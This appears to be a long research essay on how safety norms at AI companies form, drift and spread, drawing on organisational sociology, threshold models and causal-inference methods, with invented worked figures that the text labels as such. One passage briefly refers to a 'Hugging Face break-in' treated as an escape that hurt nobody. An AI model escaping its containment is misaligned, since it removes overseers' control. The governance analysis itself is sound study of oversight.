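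But the proper structure often gets in the way of the work. General rules fit particular cases badly, and different audiences want incompatible things. An organisation could reject the rules, admit that they don't work or promise to reform, but Meyer and Rowan thought each would damage its standing. Instead, many organisations decouple, meaning they keep the policy but let staff do whatever the job seems to require. They also avoid finding out how well the policy works. In Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals try to ignore information about cure rates, and schools play down measures of achievement.

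Decoupling doesn't require anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan describe a "logic of confidence and good faith", in which insiders and outsiders assume that everyone is doing their job and tactfully overlook signs that they aren't. For instance, an AI company might publish a promise to test every major model, then gradually fall into the habit of calling its new models minor updates. Two developers with nearly identical policies could therefore test very differently. Since decoupling lasts only while nobody looks closely, embedded evaluators should do more to disrupt it than another written commitment would.

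Companies that adopt a practice late seem to decouple more often, meaning that they adopt it formally but don't carry it out. Westphal and Zajac studied long-term pay plans for chief executives in the 1990s and found that late adopters, which had adopted the plans under pressure to conform, were less likely to put them into effect. They later found more decoupling at companies whose top executives had power over the board. Pressure from customers, suppliers and shareholders reduces decoupling, according to a survey of 302 senior financial executives by Stevens and colleagues. If AI companies behave similarly, those that adopt frontier safety policies late will follow them least, especially where a founder controls the board.

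A policy that exists only on paper can still change practice later. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite Lauren Edelman's finding that American organisations responded to employment equity laws by changing their structures first and their practices afterwards. Employees sometimes contribute to this change, since they may refuse to go along with decoupling, the separation of formal policy from actual practice, if it takes them too far from their professional role.

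Companies can also be more careful in private than their public claims suggest. The entrepreneurs whom Winecoff and Watkins interviewed exaggerated what their AI could do to attract investors but, by their own account, worked quite carefully in private. One explained that outsiders wanted to see an accuracy of at least 90 per cent, which the company could reach by counting an answer as correct if the right one was among the model's top five guesses, rather than its top three. Entrepreneurs have an obvious reason to call their own work rigorous, but this admission is credible because it is embarrassing.

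### Movements, staff and investors

Campaigners can make it expensive for a company to ignore them. Brayden King and Sarah Soule, in *Social Movements as Extra-Institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007), studied protests against American corporations between 1962 and 1990. Protesters usually had no formal say in company decisions, so King and Soule looked for their influence in the share price. They measured abnormal returns, the difference between a share's actual return around the time of a protest and the return expected from the wider market's movements. Protests had more effect when they concerned important groups such as workers or consumers, and when they received more press coverage. They had less effect on companies that the press had already covered heavily, perhaps because investors learned little new.

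Protesters can change a company's practices even if its managers disagree with them. A protest damages the company's reputation, investors begin to expect lost sales or trouble with staff, and managers may make concessions to limit the damage. The advocates then succeed by creating material pressure, as they do when staff threaten to resign.

AI developers differ in which of these pressures they feel. They are probably most sensitive to pressure from staff, because researchers can easily leave for a rival. A campaign that convinces twenty researchers may achieve more than one that convinces a million members of the public. Pressure from investors is less certain to work. A privately owned developer has no daily share price, so its investors mostly express their doubts when it next raises money, and they have little leverage while money is plentiful. One entrepreneur in Winecoff and Watkins's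 study said that investors came looking for AI companies, and a company with several offers can decline one with awkward conditions.

Which company adopts a practice also affects whether others follow. Forrest Briscoe and Sean Safford found in 2008 that a contested practice spread more readily after a firm known for opposing it adopted it. Boxenbaum and Jonsson explain that such an adoption signals to other firms that the practice is no longer very controversial. By this reasoning, a safety pledge from a developer that had ridiculed such pledges would influence other developers more than another pledge from Anthropic.

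Some of the pressure comes from insiders. Sociologists use the term institutional entrepreneur for someone who invests effort and resources in changing the rules of a field, often because the new rules would suit them. An employee of an AI company knows who approves a launch and which deadlines are real, so she can add a test to the checklist her colleagues already use instead of asking them to accept a new principle. But the job that gives her this knowledge also shapes what she thinks is realistic, which sociologists call the paradox of embedded agency. A safety researcher at the company is more likely to ask for a better test than to demand a halt to development, as an outside campaigner might.

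Professional staff can also hold back a practice. Stefan Jonsson found that mutual fund companies with a strong group of financial analysts were slower to offer index funds, which conflicted with the analysts' professional norms. AI researchers who believe in publishing everything might resist staged release for a similar reason, even if their managers favoured it.

### How standards slip

A safety practice can erode even when it has no opponents. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the idea of normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) retells the case and applies the idea to AI companies.

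Engineers had recorded damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came back safely, so the organisation gradually came to regard the damage as acceptable. By the night before the Challenger disaster, engineers worried about the freezing forecast had to show that the launch was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. In Vaughan's account, the managers sincerely believed it was safe, because years of uneventful flights had changed what counted as safe. She rejected the idea that they had knowingly gambled with lives to keep to the schedule.

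In normalisation, the standard itself changes and people follow the procedures throughout, whereas in decoupling the written standard stays the same while practice departs from it. Normalisation also doesn't require the norm revisionists of McKeown's theory, who argue openly for exceptions. For example, a developer might require two weeks of red teaming before each release, then cut this to ten days for one urgent launch. If nothing goes wrong, ten days looks sufficient and becomes the starting point for the next urgent launch.

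Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind such drift and argue that all four operate at AI companies. Production pressure makes safety work look like delay, so people who want caution have to justify it. Earlier success gives false assurance, so companies treat each uneventful release as proof that their tests are good enough. Structural secrecy arises when the division of labour keeps warnings from people who could act on them, as when a safety team's findings never reach those deciding on a launch. The fourth mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. The paper's example is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that had two crashes, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Boeing's own employees had done much of the certification work that the Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to oversee. AI companies likewise write, apply and enforce most of their own safety policies.

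Barkett and colleagues describe the paper's main contribution as "conceptual rather than empirical", and its evidence supports no stronger claim. Its three historical cases are all accidents, chosen because investigators documented them thoroughly. They show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster, because the paper leaves out organisations that drifted without one. Barkett and colleagues also concede that rewritten safety policies and the departure of safety researchers are just as consistent with companies learning from experience as with drift.

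These explanations suggest a way to separate learning from normalisation. If companies are learning, their policy revisions should follow new safety findings, whereas if standards are slipping, revisions should follow competitive events and the language should become more permissive over time. But a rival's new model is often both kinds of event, because it threatens the company's market position and may also reveal something about what such models can safely do. Researchers could avoid this problem by studying events of only one kind, such as a rival's price cut or an academic paper about a flaw in testing.

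AI also lacks the settled standards that make deviance visible in other fields. Shuttle engineers could measure the damage to a seal, but AI developers often cannot tell whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning sign or normal for such models. Without mature standards, whatever companies currently do tends to become the standard, which makes drift more likely and harder to prove.

If Vaughan's idea applies to AI, a run of successful releases may be enough to weaken a safety norm, even without a shock or an opponent. Incidents that do little damage, like the Hugging Face break-in, could have the same effect if people conclude that even an escape hurts nobody. Advocates who keep reminding a company of its near misses may therefore matter most in quiet periods, when they appear to be changing nothing.

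### Thresholds and chains of adoption

Copying, pressure and drift explain why one company might change. Predicting what an industry will do also requires a rule for how companies' decisions affect one another. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) provides a simple one, in which each person has a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. It is the point where the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

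Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and eventually everybody riots. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would report a radical mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

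The same arithmetic applies to companies. Let N(t) be the number of companies that have adopted a practice after round t. Then N(t+1) is the number whose threshold is no higher than N(t), and the process stops when N no longer changes.

In a hypothetical case, five AI developers, A to E, are deciding whether to delay each release for outside testing. Each has a threshold, the number of others that must adopt the practice before it will. The thresholds are 0, 1, 3, 3 and 4. A adopts the practice unprompted and B follows. C and D each need three others to have adopted, but only two have, so adoption stops there. The table shows the possible effects of persuasion and of a shock, here an alarming incident that lowers every positive threshold by 1.

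| What happens | Thresholds of A, B, C, D, E | Who adopts, in order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 1, 3, 3, 4 | A, then B | 2 |
| Advocates persuade C to act after two others | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | A, B, C, D, E, one at a time | 5 |
| A shock affects everyone | 0, 0, 2, 2, 3 | A and B, then C and D, then E | 5 |
| The same shock hits a more reluctant industry, with thresholds of 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 | Nobody | 0 |
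| Advocates fully convince A and B in the reluctant industry, with no shock | 0, 0, 3, 4, 4 | A and B | 2 |
| Advocates convince A and B, then the shock comes | 0, 0, 2, 3, 3 | A and B, then C, then D and E | 5 |

A historian who knew only that all five companies had adopted outside testing could not tell whether persuasion or a shock was responsible. The order of adoption gives a clue, because persuading C sets off a chain of single adoptions, while the shock leads companies to adopt in clusters. If A and B had already adopted before the shock, the only visible difference would be whether C and D adopted together or one after the other, which in practice might be a matter of days.

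In the reluctant industry, the shock alone leads no company to adopt the practice, because each is still waiting for another to go first. Persuasion alone convinces only two companies, A and B. When persuasion and the shock are combined, all five adopt. Observers would probably credit the shock, since the last three companies adopted right after it, and forget the years spent convincing A and B.

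Advocates may also need to change fewer minds than they think. In the first industry, making one company slightly less cautious was enough. Granovetter found a similar sensitivity in a crowd of 100 whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As he spread the thresholds more widely around that average, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2. Such a change would not show up in a survey that reported the average executive's attitude to a safety practice.

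The order in which companies adopt a practice is not conclusive evidence of why they adopted it. Copying can look like a response to a shared shock when some companies have more influence than others. In Granovetter's model, people can give extra weight to their friends. Suppose that C and D count B double because it leads the industry. A and B then weigh as much as three ordinary companies, so C and D adopt together even though there was no shock. A response to a shared shock can also look like copying. In Max Weber's example, people who open their umbrellas at the start of a shower are reacting to the rain, not to one another.

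Thresholds are also hard to measure before anyone acts. Researchers can infer them from the order of adoption, but Granovetter admitted that this is circular unless they use the results to predict something else. David Dozier tried this in 1977 with family planning in 23 Korean villages. He used 18 villages to estimate how women's characteristics affected their thresholds and the other five to test the predictions. The method beat standard ones only when the characteristics explained more than about half of the variation in thresholds. There are far too few frontier developers for this kind of test.

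We can't infer what someone thinks is right from their threshold. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom disapproved of breaking the law but joined in because refusing would have lost them status. An AI executive may similarly believe that everyone should slow down and still refuse to go first. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* described their companies as being in roughly this position. News that two rivals had already slowed down might move such an executive even if more argument about the danger didn't. A company that adopts a practice in secret doesn't count towards anyone else's threshold, so advocates can sometimes restart a stalled process just by publicising what companies have already done.

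Pacing may not fit Granovetter's simple model, in which once enough others have joined to make joining worthwhile, it stays worthwhile. He gave the exception of a restaurant, which puts off diners when it is empty or packed. A developer might likewise slow down after two rivals do, then speed up once all the others have slowed, because it could then take the lead. With preferences like these, the number of participants may never settle, and companies could adopt and abandon pacing several times even if their managers' beliefs about the risk stayed the same.

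## How could the effect of a shock be told apart from the effect of persuasion?

The claim that a shock changed a company's safety practice implies that the company would have carried on as before without the shock. Researchers cannot observe this counterfactual, so they have to compare companies or reconstruct decisions from minutes, drafts and dates.

### Two questions instead of one

Researchers need to ask separately whether the change would have come without the shock and whether it would have come without the advocates. The answer to both questions can be no, so evidence that the shock was necessary does not count against the advocates. In the threshold model, all five companies in the reluctant industry adopted outside testing only when persuasion and a shock were combined.

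Let Y(s, a) be 1 if a company adopts a practice and 0 if it doesn't, where s is 1 if the shock occurs and a is 1 if the advocates are active. When a company adopts a practice after both a shock and a campaign, we observe only that Y(1, 1) = 1. The shock was necessary if Y(0, 1) = 0, and the advocates were necessary if Y(1, 0) = 0.

If Y(0, 1) and Y(1, 0) are both 1, either cause alone might have been enough, or neither mattered and the company was responding to something else, such as a new law. To tell which is true, a researcher also needs Y(0, 0), the outcome with no shock and no advocates.

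Whether a shock was necessary for a change depends on how precisely the researcher describes the change. A company that adopted outside testing in September might have adopted it two years later without the shock. In that case, the shock was necessary for adoption by September but not for eventual adoption. "Without the advocates" is also vague, since it could mean without last month's open letter or without everyone who has warned about AI since 2016. It is easy to imagine the same companies without the letter, but some of them might not exist without all those people.

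### Why the causes are hard to separate

A confounder influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, so it can create or hide a link between them. The AI industry has several confounders, partly because it is small and the same people hold several roles.

People worried about AI risk helped found some of the leading companies and took jobs at others. Founders who expected very powerful AI early on had reason both to invest heavily in capabilities and to worry about safety. Their companies may therefore have both the strongest models and the most safety practices, even if neither led to the other. Such a company may also respond strongly to an incident because of who works there, and a researcher who looks only at the dates will attribute the response to the incident.

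Safety researchers also build many of the tests that reveal new capabilities, and some help write the response. METR's web page *Published company policies* offers what METR calls illustrative drafts of safety frameworks, along with help for laboratories exploring such policies. If a company tightens its policy after METR finds a dangerous ability in its model, both the discovery and the wording of the new rule may have come from METR.

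Advances in AI can also change safety norms by creating advocates. An engineer who watches a model finish a week of her work in an afternoon may sign an open letter the following month. If the letter then persuades her employer to change its norms, both the shock and the advocacy were necessary, because the shock worked through the advocacy. Holding the amount of advocacy constant, a common statistical method for isolating the shock's effect, is therefore misleading because it removes the part of that effect that works through advocacy.

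A company that expects a new legal duty may adopt the practice early and describe it as a matter of principle, so the effect of regulation can look like conviction. The wording sometimes reveals this. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of companies' safety policies and found that a compliance document from Anthropic follows a California law almost word for word. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and this version of the document dates from July, so Anthropic was describing a duty it already had. Similar wording in a document that predates a law would suggest that the company was preparing for it. Regulation can also loosen voluntary commitments. Microsoft had promised to discuss possible improvements to its policy every six months, then changed this to every twelve, citing alignment with regulatory obligations in its change log.

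Executives' stated reasons may be strategic. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) recommends treating testimony as evidence that a particular source made a statement, then asking how likely the source was to make it under each explanation. In the paper's example, a president's adviser claims that Congress accepted a pension reform because the president had appealed to the public. The adviser would probably say this if it were true, but he might also say it if the president's staff had bribed members of Congress. Similarly, an AI executive who gave in to staff or regulators might credit "the evidence" for the change of mind because that sounds better.

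### What each explanation predicts

The best way to avoid fitting an explanation to the facts afterwards is to write down what each explanation predicts before looking closely at the case. The predictions below assume that a company adopts a safety practice some time after a shock, and that advocates had been asking for something similar.

| Evidence | If the shock was necessary and the advocates were not | If the advocates were necessary and the shock was not | If both were necessary |
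|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Adoption within weeks or months of the shock, with little preparation before it | Adoption after meetings, campaigns or hires, possibly in a quiet period | A proposal makes little progress for years, then succeeds soon after the shock |
| Order of adoption | The companies most exposed to the danger act first, whatever their ties to advocates | The companies with the closest ties to advocates act first, whatever their exposure | Companies with close ties act first, but only after the shock |
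| Content | A new fix for the particular fault | An older proposal, including parts unrelated to the fault | An older proposal, adapted to the fault |
| Who moves | Security, legal and product managers | Researchers and executives who had engaged with the argument | Managers who had resisted give way to colleagues who had pressed for the change |
| Cost borne | No more than the danger seems to justify commercially | Sometimes more than the company can expect to recover | Costly steps begin after the shock, mostly at companies that were already sympathetic |
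| Persistence | The practice weakens once attention and danger fade | The practice continues, and the company excuses any breach | It continues where staff already supported it and lapses elsewhere |

A rule's content is probably the most useful evidence because researchers can date it. If a company adopts a rule that somebody published two years before the incident, the incident cannot have inspired the rule. The advocates may still not have been necessary, because without them the company's engineers might have written a different rule that was just as strict. In that case, the advocates would have determined the rule's wording but not whether the company acted.

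Timing is much weaker evidence than it seems, because companies choose when to announce their decisions. The order in which companies adopt a norm is most informative when those most exposed to a shock are not those with the closest ties to advocates. If the company with the strongest model also employs the most safety researchers, every explanation in the table predicts that it will adopt the norm first. A researcher would learn more from a company with strong models and few safety researchers, or from one with weaker models and many safety researchers.

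How long a safety practice lasts can also help tell the two effects apart. If a company keeps up a practice for years after an isolated incident, this is evidence of persuasion, because people forget incidents and engineers may have repaired the cause. The same persistence is much weaker evidence after a capability gain because the original pressure on the company remains. Rivals usually match the gain within months, so the danger may still be growing a year later.

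### Tracing a single decision

Process tracing tests causal explanations of a single case by checking for the evidence each one predicts at the steps between cause and outcome. Researchers try to establish who knew about a problem, who proposed a response, who objected and what removed the objection. In *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), Stephen Van Evera described four tests for such evidence, which differ in whether an explanation must pass to survive and whether passing is enough to accept it.

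Suppose that three weeks after an incident, a company pledges to let outsiders test its models, and a researcher suspects that it wouldn't have made the pledge without the incident. If the chief executive mentions the incident in the announcement, this explanation passes a straw-in-the-wind test, which supports it slightly but doesn't establish it. The explanation could be true even if the chief executive didn't mention the incident.

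A hoop test can rule out an explanation, but passing it does little to confirm one. For the incident to explain the pledge, the people who approved the pledge must have known about the incident at the time. Minutes showing that they approved it a week before the incident would rule out this explanation. Minutes showing approval a week afterwards would support it only slightly, because everybody in the industry had heard the news by then.

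Passing a smoking-gun test, by contrast, strongly confirms an explanation, while failing it weakens the explanation only slightly. The researcher might find an email in which a manager who had blocked outside testing for a year withdraws her objection and names the incident as the reason. Few companies leave such emails where researchers can read them, so failing to find one is only weak evidence against the explanation.

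A doubly decisive test would confirm one explanation and eliminate its rivals, but evidence complete enough for such a test is rare. For example, the company's records might show that the same directors rejected the pledge a month before the incident and accepted an identical text a month after it, with no change in the law, the market or the arguments put to them.

Andrew Bennett notes in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* that a smoking gun does not exclude other explanations. This is important when two causes may both have been necessary. The manager's email would show that the incident removed her objection, but she might have had no pledge to approve if advocates hadn't spent the previous year drafting it. The advocates' role therefore needs its own tests. The claim that they contributed passes a hoop test only if somebody at the company saw their proposal before the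 decision. For a smoking gun, a researcher could look for an odd phrase or a mistake from the proposal that reappears in the company's text.

Fairfield and Charman prefer not to use the four categories, because evidence usually supports an explanation to a greater or lesser degree rather than giving a simple pass or fail. For example, the minutes that predate the incident rule out the shock explanation only if the directors had no earlier warning. If engineers had been reporting near misses for weeks, the directors might have been responding to the same danger before the public heard of it, and the minutes would count much less against that explanation.

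### A worked example with invented figures

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, states how far a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence in a hypothesis. In its simplest form, it multiplies the odds held beforehand by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose the hypothesis is that an incident was necessary for a company's pledge. The rival hypothesis is that the company would have made the pledge anyway, because its own researchers had already convinced its executives. Fairfield and Charman insist on a definite rival because a hypothesis can be false in countless ways, and the evidence would be more likely under some of them than under others. The researcher starts with odds of 1:1, giving each hypothesis a probability of 50 per cent. These odds and all the figures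 that follow are invented.

The company makes the pledge within weeks of the incident. The researcher judges the probability of a pledge this soon to be 0.6 if the incident was necessary, but only 0.15 if the company would have made the pledge anyway, because it could then have come at almost any time. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.15 = 4, and the odds become 4:1, or 80 per cent.

Eight months later, with no new incident, the company takes another costly step by delaying a profitable model for more testing. This is less likely if its caution depended on the incident, so the researcher gives the delay a probability of 0.2 if the hypothesis is true and 0.5 if it is false. The ratio is 0.4, so the odds fall to 4 × 0.4 = 1.6:1, and the probability falls from 80 per cent after the pledge to about 62 per cent.

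The calculation assumes that the early pledge does not change the probability of the later delay, whether or not the hypothesis is true. This is doubtful, because a company that has made a public pledge may feel bound to honour it with further steps. Suppose the pledge raises the probability of the delay from 0.2 to 0.4 if the incident was necessary, and leaves it at 0.5 if not. The ratio for the delay is then 0.8, the odds are 3.2:1 and the final probability is 76 per cent. Fairfield and Charman require researchers to judge each new piece of evidence in the light of the evidence already counted, but admit that this can be extremely hard in practice.

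Leaving out a rival can do more harm than misjudging a probability. Suppose a third possibility is that the company would have made the pledge without the incident because it expected a law. If the three explanations start out equally likely, and this one gives the quick pledge a probability of 0.5 and the later delay 0.4, the results change a lot:

| Explanation | Quick pledge | Later delay | Product | Final probability |
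|---|---|---|---|---|
| The incident was necessary | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 30% |
| The company was already convinced | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 | 19% |
| The company expected a law | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 51% |

The most likely explanation is now one that the original comparison left out. So a researcher who thinks of a rival explanation halfway through has to start again with new odds for every hypothesis.

Even the quick pledge is fairly weak evidence. Fairfield and Charman measure evidence in decibels, where each tenfold increase in the likelihood ratio adds 10. A ratio of 4 is about 6 decibels, which they call salient but not decisive. They suggest treating roughly 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000 to 1, as decisive. The pledge and the delay together amount to only about 2 decibels.

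Fairfield and Charman tried the method on a 2005 tax reform in Chile, using six observations to compare four explanations. They warn that putting numbers on qualitative evidence is partly arbitrary. The method may be most useful for showing where people disagree. For example, two historians of AI who reach opposite conclusions might find that they disagree only about how likely an already persuaded company was to wait for an incident before acting. They could then look for evidence on that point.

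A result of 62 per cent also leaves open whether the advocates were necessary, because the incident and the advocates could both have been necessary. The researcher must do a second calculation for the advocates, with its own rival explanations and evidence.

### Comparing companies that face the same shock

Researchers can also use a difference-in-differences comparison, which measures how much two groups of companies change after the same event and subtracts one change from the other. One group would have strong ties to the safety community, perhaps because its companies employ many safety researchers or have long worked with outside evaluators, and the other would have weak ties.

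Suppose researchers score each company's safety commitments from 0 to 10 before and after a major incident. With invented scores, the averages might be:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong ties | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| Weak ties | 3 | 4 | +1 |

The estimate is (7 − 4) − (4 − 3) = 2. Subtracting each group's earlier score accounts for companies with strong ties already being more cautious. Subtracting the other group's change removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a new law or general alarm. The remaining 2 points estimate how much strong ties added to the response. They don't measure the effect of the shock itself, because every company experienced it and there is no unexposed group to compare them with.

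The estimate depends mainly on the assumption that, without their strong ties, the first group would also have risen by 1 point, from 4 to 5. Researchers can check whether the two groups' scores moved in parallel for a year or two before the incident. They should also check that the incident was equally alarming for both groups. If the companies with strong ties also have the most capable models, they had more to fear from the incident, and the extra 2 points may reflect this greater exposure instead of persuasion.

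There are also too few companies for much confidence. With three in each group, there are only 20 ways to divide the six. If ties made no difference and each division were equally likely, even the most extreme result would turn up by luck once in 20 times. Zhu had a similar problem when comparing companies that explain policy revisions in prose with companies that publish itemised lists. The first group left 70 per cent of changes unmentioned and the second 61 per cent, but with only eight revisions to compare, a gap at least that large appeared in 13 per cent of the possible groupings.

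The groups are not really separate, which weakens the comparison further. Staff at companies with weak ties read the same reports and attend the same conferences as staff at the other companies, and some used to work there. The more persuasion spreads between the groups, the more the method understates its effect. Suppose the companies with weak ties rose from 3 to 4 only because they copied the others. Without the copying, they would have stayed at 3 and the estimated effect of persuasion would have been 3.

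The design would be stronger if it also scored something the safety community doesn't campaign about, such as how companies handle copyright complaints. If the companies with strong ties to that community also improved more on copyright, the likely explanation is better management or more money. If they improved more only on the dangers that safety researchers emphasise, the case for persuasion is better, although six companies is still a very small sample.

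### Coding the revisions of safety policies

Researchers can get many more observations from each company's policy than a single score, because a policy contains dozens of commitments and companies revise them at known dates. Researchers can list the commitments in each version, find each one in the next, and record whether the company strengthened, weakened or removed it. For example, a coder would record that Meta weakened a commitment when it changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

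To study causes, researchers would also need a list of shocks and campaigns, with the date and subject of each. They should finish the list before they see the coded revisions, so they aren't tempted to include only events that seem to have had an effect. They could then check whether commitments on a subject change more often after events on that subject. If a theft of model files affects commitments, those on security should tighten afterwards while those on biological weapons stay much the same. Researchers could start by sorting the commitments into the categories in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, such as accountability and the timing and frequency of evaluations.

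A dated collection of earlier proposals would help to identify persuasion. If a revised policy contains a rule from an open letter or an expert report, a researcher can record how old the idea was when the company adopted it. One complication is that two companies may have similar policies because both started from the same example by METR, even if neither copied the other and no shock prompted the policies.

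Zhu has done much of the first half of this work. Zhu assembled 43 published versions of policies from 12 developers and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. Companies changed 306 existing commitments in ways that mattered, and 230 of these changes (75 per cent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. A researcher who only counted new policies could easily miss this and conclude that safety norms were steadily getting stronger.

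Zhu did not match the revisions to incidents or campaigns. The closest Zhu came was to compare revisions made before and after the Californian law took effect. The share of weakened commitments was 78 per cent before and 72 per cent after, and Zhu makes no causal claim about the difference. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, 2025) scored policies mainly as they stood at one time. No published study appears to have tested a full set of policy revisions against dated shocks and campaigns, though one may exist.

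Zhu used the revisions to compare two explanations from sociology. One is that changes go unmentioned because the people who write the change logs don't know about everything their colleagues altered. In that case, there is no obvious reason for weakened commitments to go unmentioned more often than strengthened ones. The other is that companies decouple policy from practice, in which case they should disclose weakened commitments less often. In their own accounts of the revisions, companies failed to identify 70 per cent of the weakened commitments and 52 per cent of the strengthened ones, which favours decoupling. But the support is fairly weak, because the figures fall to 33 and 30 per cent if vague mentions count as disclosure.

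The coding seems reliable enough for a study of causes. Zhu was the only human coder, and Anthropic's Claude models did much of the work. On a sample of 50 commitments, two other Claude models agreed closely with Zhu's final decisions about how each commitment had changed. They agreed much less about whether the company had disclosed the change, but a study of causes would depend mostly on the direction of change. Because Anthropic's own policies are among those coded, independent human coders should still check at least some of them.

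Dates would be a bigger problem than coding. Anthropic waited 13 months between the first and second versions of its policy, but published five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Any event between those dates was therefore followed by a new version within about six weeks, whether or not it had any influence. Researchers have to compare the number of changes after an event with the number expected by chance. If the two months after each shock make up 40 per cent of the period studied, about 40 per cent of changes should fall there by chance, and only a larger share would be evidence of an effect.

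Some revisions are also scheduled. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to reassess their policies at least once a year, so a revision may follow an incident only because it was due. Other revisions are easy to miss, as when Meta replaced a policy with a file that narrowed the policy's scope but kept the same version number.

Policy revisions also don't show changes that nobody writes down. A company can shorten its tests without revising its written policy, which is the kind of gradual drift that Barkett and colleagues worry about. To find out when such a change happened, researchers would need launch schedules and testing records. Companies seldom publish these, but embedded evaluators might be able to see them.

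## How did safety ideas enter the companies before models seemed dangerous?

The years up to 2022 come closest to a test of persuasion alone, because models then gave developers little reason for alarm and governments weren't pressing them to hold back. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, reports that policymakers were not openly considering limits on the spread of AI capabilities between 2019 and 2021. Yet OpenAI restricted access to two language models in those years, and a leading conference began rejecting papers on ethical grounds. Google had already given up a military contract after its staff objected. Capability shocks and expected laws can't easily explain these changes, although revenue and the fear of losing staff might.

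### From online forums to jobs at AI companies

People worried about intelligent machines long before anyone could build one. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that "the dominance of the machine" would come nearer as machines became more efficient, according to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. From the early 2000s a community grew around such fears. It drew on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited time and money, and on longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to people who will live centuries from now. To a longtermist, even a small chance of human extinction matters enormously. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which argued that AI could cause extinction, became one of the community's standard books.

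Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University studied how this community formed and what kept it going by looking at four of its activities: online community-building (web forums and careers advice), AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. According to a talk announcement from CITP, the Princeton centre where they worked, they concluded that members had spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so they would keep influencing the debate about AI.

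Careers advice was the most direct route into the companies. Ahmed described it in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, told readers to choose problems that were important, tractable and neglected, and argued that AI risk was all three. Its jobs board listed posts at OpenAI and Anthropic as ways to reduce the danger. A student who accepted the argument could be working at a leading developer a few years later, without anyone at the company having to persuade her.

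The forums let people contribute without a university post. Contributors posted research without peer review and built on one another's work quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. Forecasting helps explain the urgency. Someone who expects human-level AI within five years may see a clumsy text generator as an early warning, while someone who expects it in a century will probably see a toy. Safety research was harder to judge. Much of it concerned alignment, making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and Ahmed's team asked people working on it how they could tell they were making progress. Ahmed thinks the community has few specific successes to point to.

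According to Ahmed, the community was still fairly small in 2022 but very well funded. That year the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed a grant-maker, the FTX Future Fund, which paid for many of the community's organisations and projects. The fund closed when his exchange went bankrupt, but the community carried on.

Ahmed thinks the speculative fears of the people she studied drew money and political attention away from present harms, such as wrongful arrests based on mistaken face recognition matches. She also complains that prominent members never have to explain what we stand to lose if they are wrong. But she found most of her interviewees earnest, and her account of how they found jobs doesn't depend on whether their fears are justified. A more serious limitation for the question of what changes safety norms is that all four activities took place largely outside company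 decision-making, so the study can show how people and ideas reached the companies but not whether they changed any releases.

Ahmed also gives the material explanation some support. She recalls that when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many sceptics on the fringes of the community suddenly became very worried. They had apparently heard the arguments for years without being convinced.

### Do AI safety researchers form an epistemic community?

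Ahmed and her colleagues call the group an epistemic community, meaning that it has clear shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Haas's stricter definition also requires shared causal beliefs and a common policy aim.

The AI safety community meets much of the definition of an epistemic community. Members value humanity's long-term survival and believe that a very capable AI system could cause a catastrophe if its goals differed from those its developers intended. They also believe that alignment research can make this less likely. They have their own ways of judging claims, including forum debate and explicit forecasts. Their most general policy aim is for developers to treat catastrophic risk as part of their job.

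Beyond that general aim, they disagree a lot. Ahmed describes some members who want to stop development until there are proper safeguards and others who are content for companies to regulate themselves. The boundaries of the field are also disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that defining AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk. That definition would include researchers who study bias in hiring software, but many of them see themselves as part of a different field, often called AI ethics, with different priorities.

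Division alone doesn't disqualify the community, since Adler also found factions among the experts behind nuclear arms control. The belief in catastrophic risk also had support well beyond the forums. In a 2022 survey that Shevlane cites, 36 per cent of AI researchers thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war. Still, an executive who consulted researchers at random would have heard more doubt than agreement.

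Critics have also questioned the community's standards of proof. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community outside academia, and perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. Haas required only that members share their standards, so a community that relies on forum posts can meet his definition as well as one that relies on journals. But he thought experts gain influence because leaders recognise their expertise, and unreviewed forum posts are a poor way to persuade a sceptical computer scientist.

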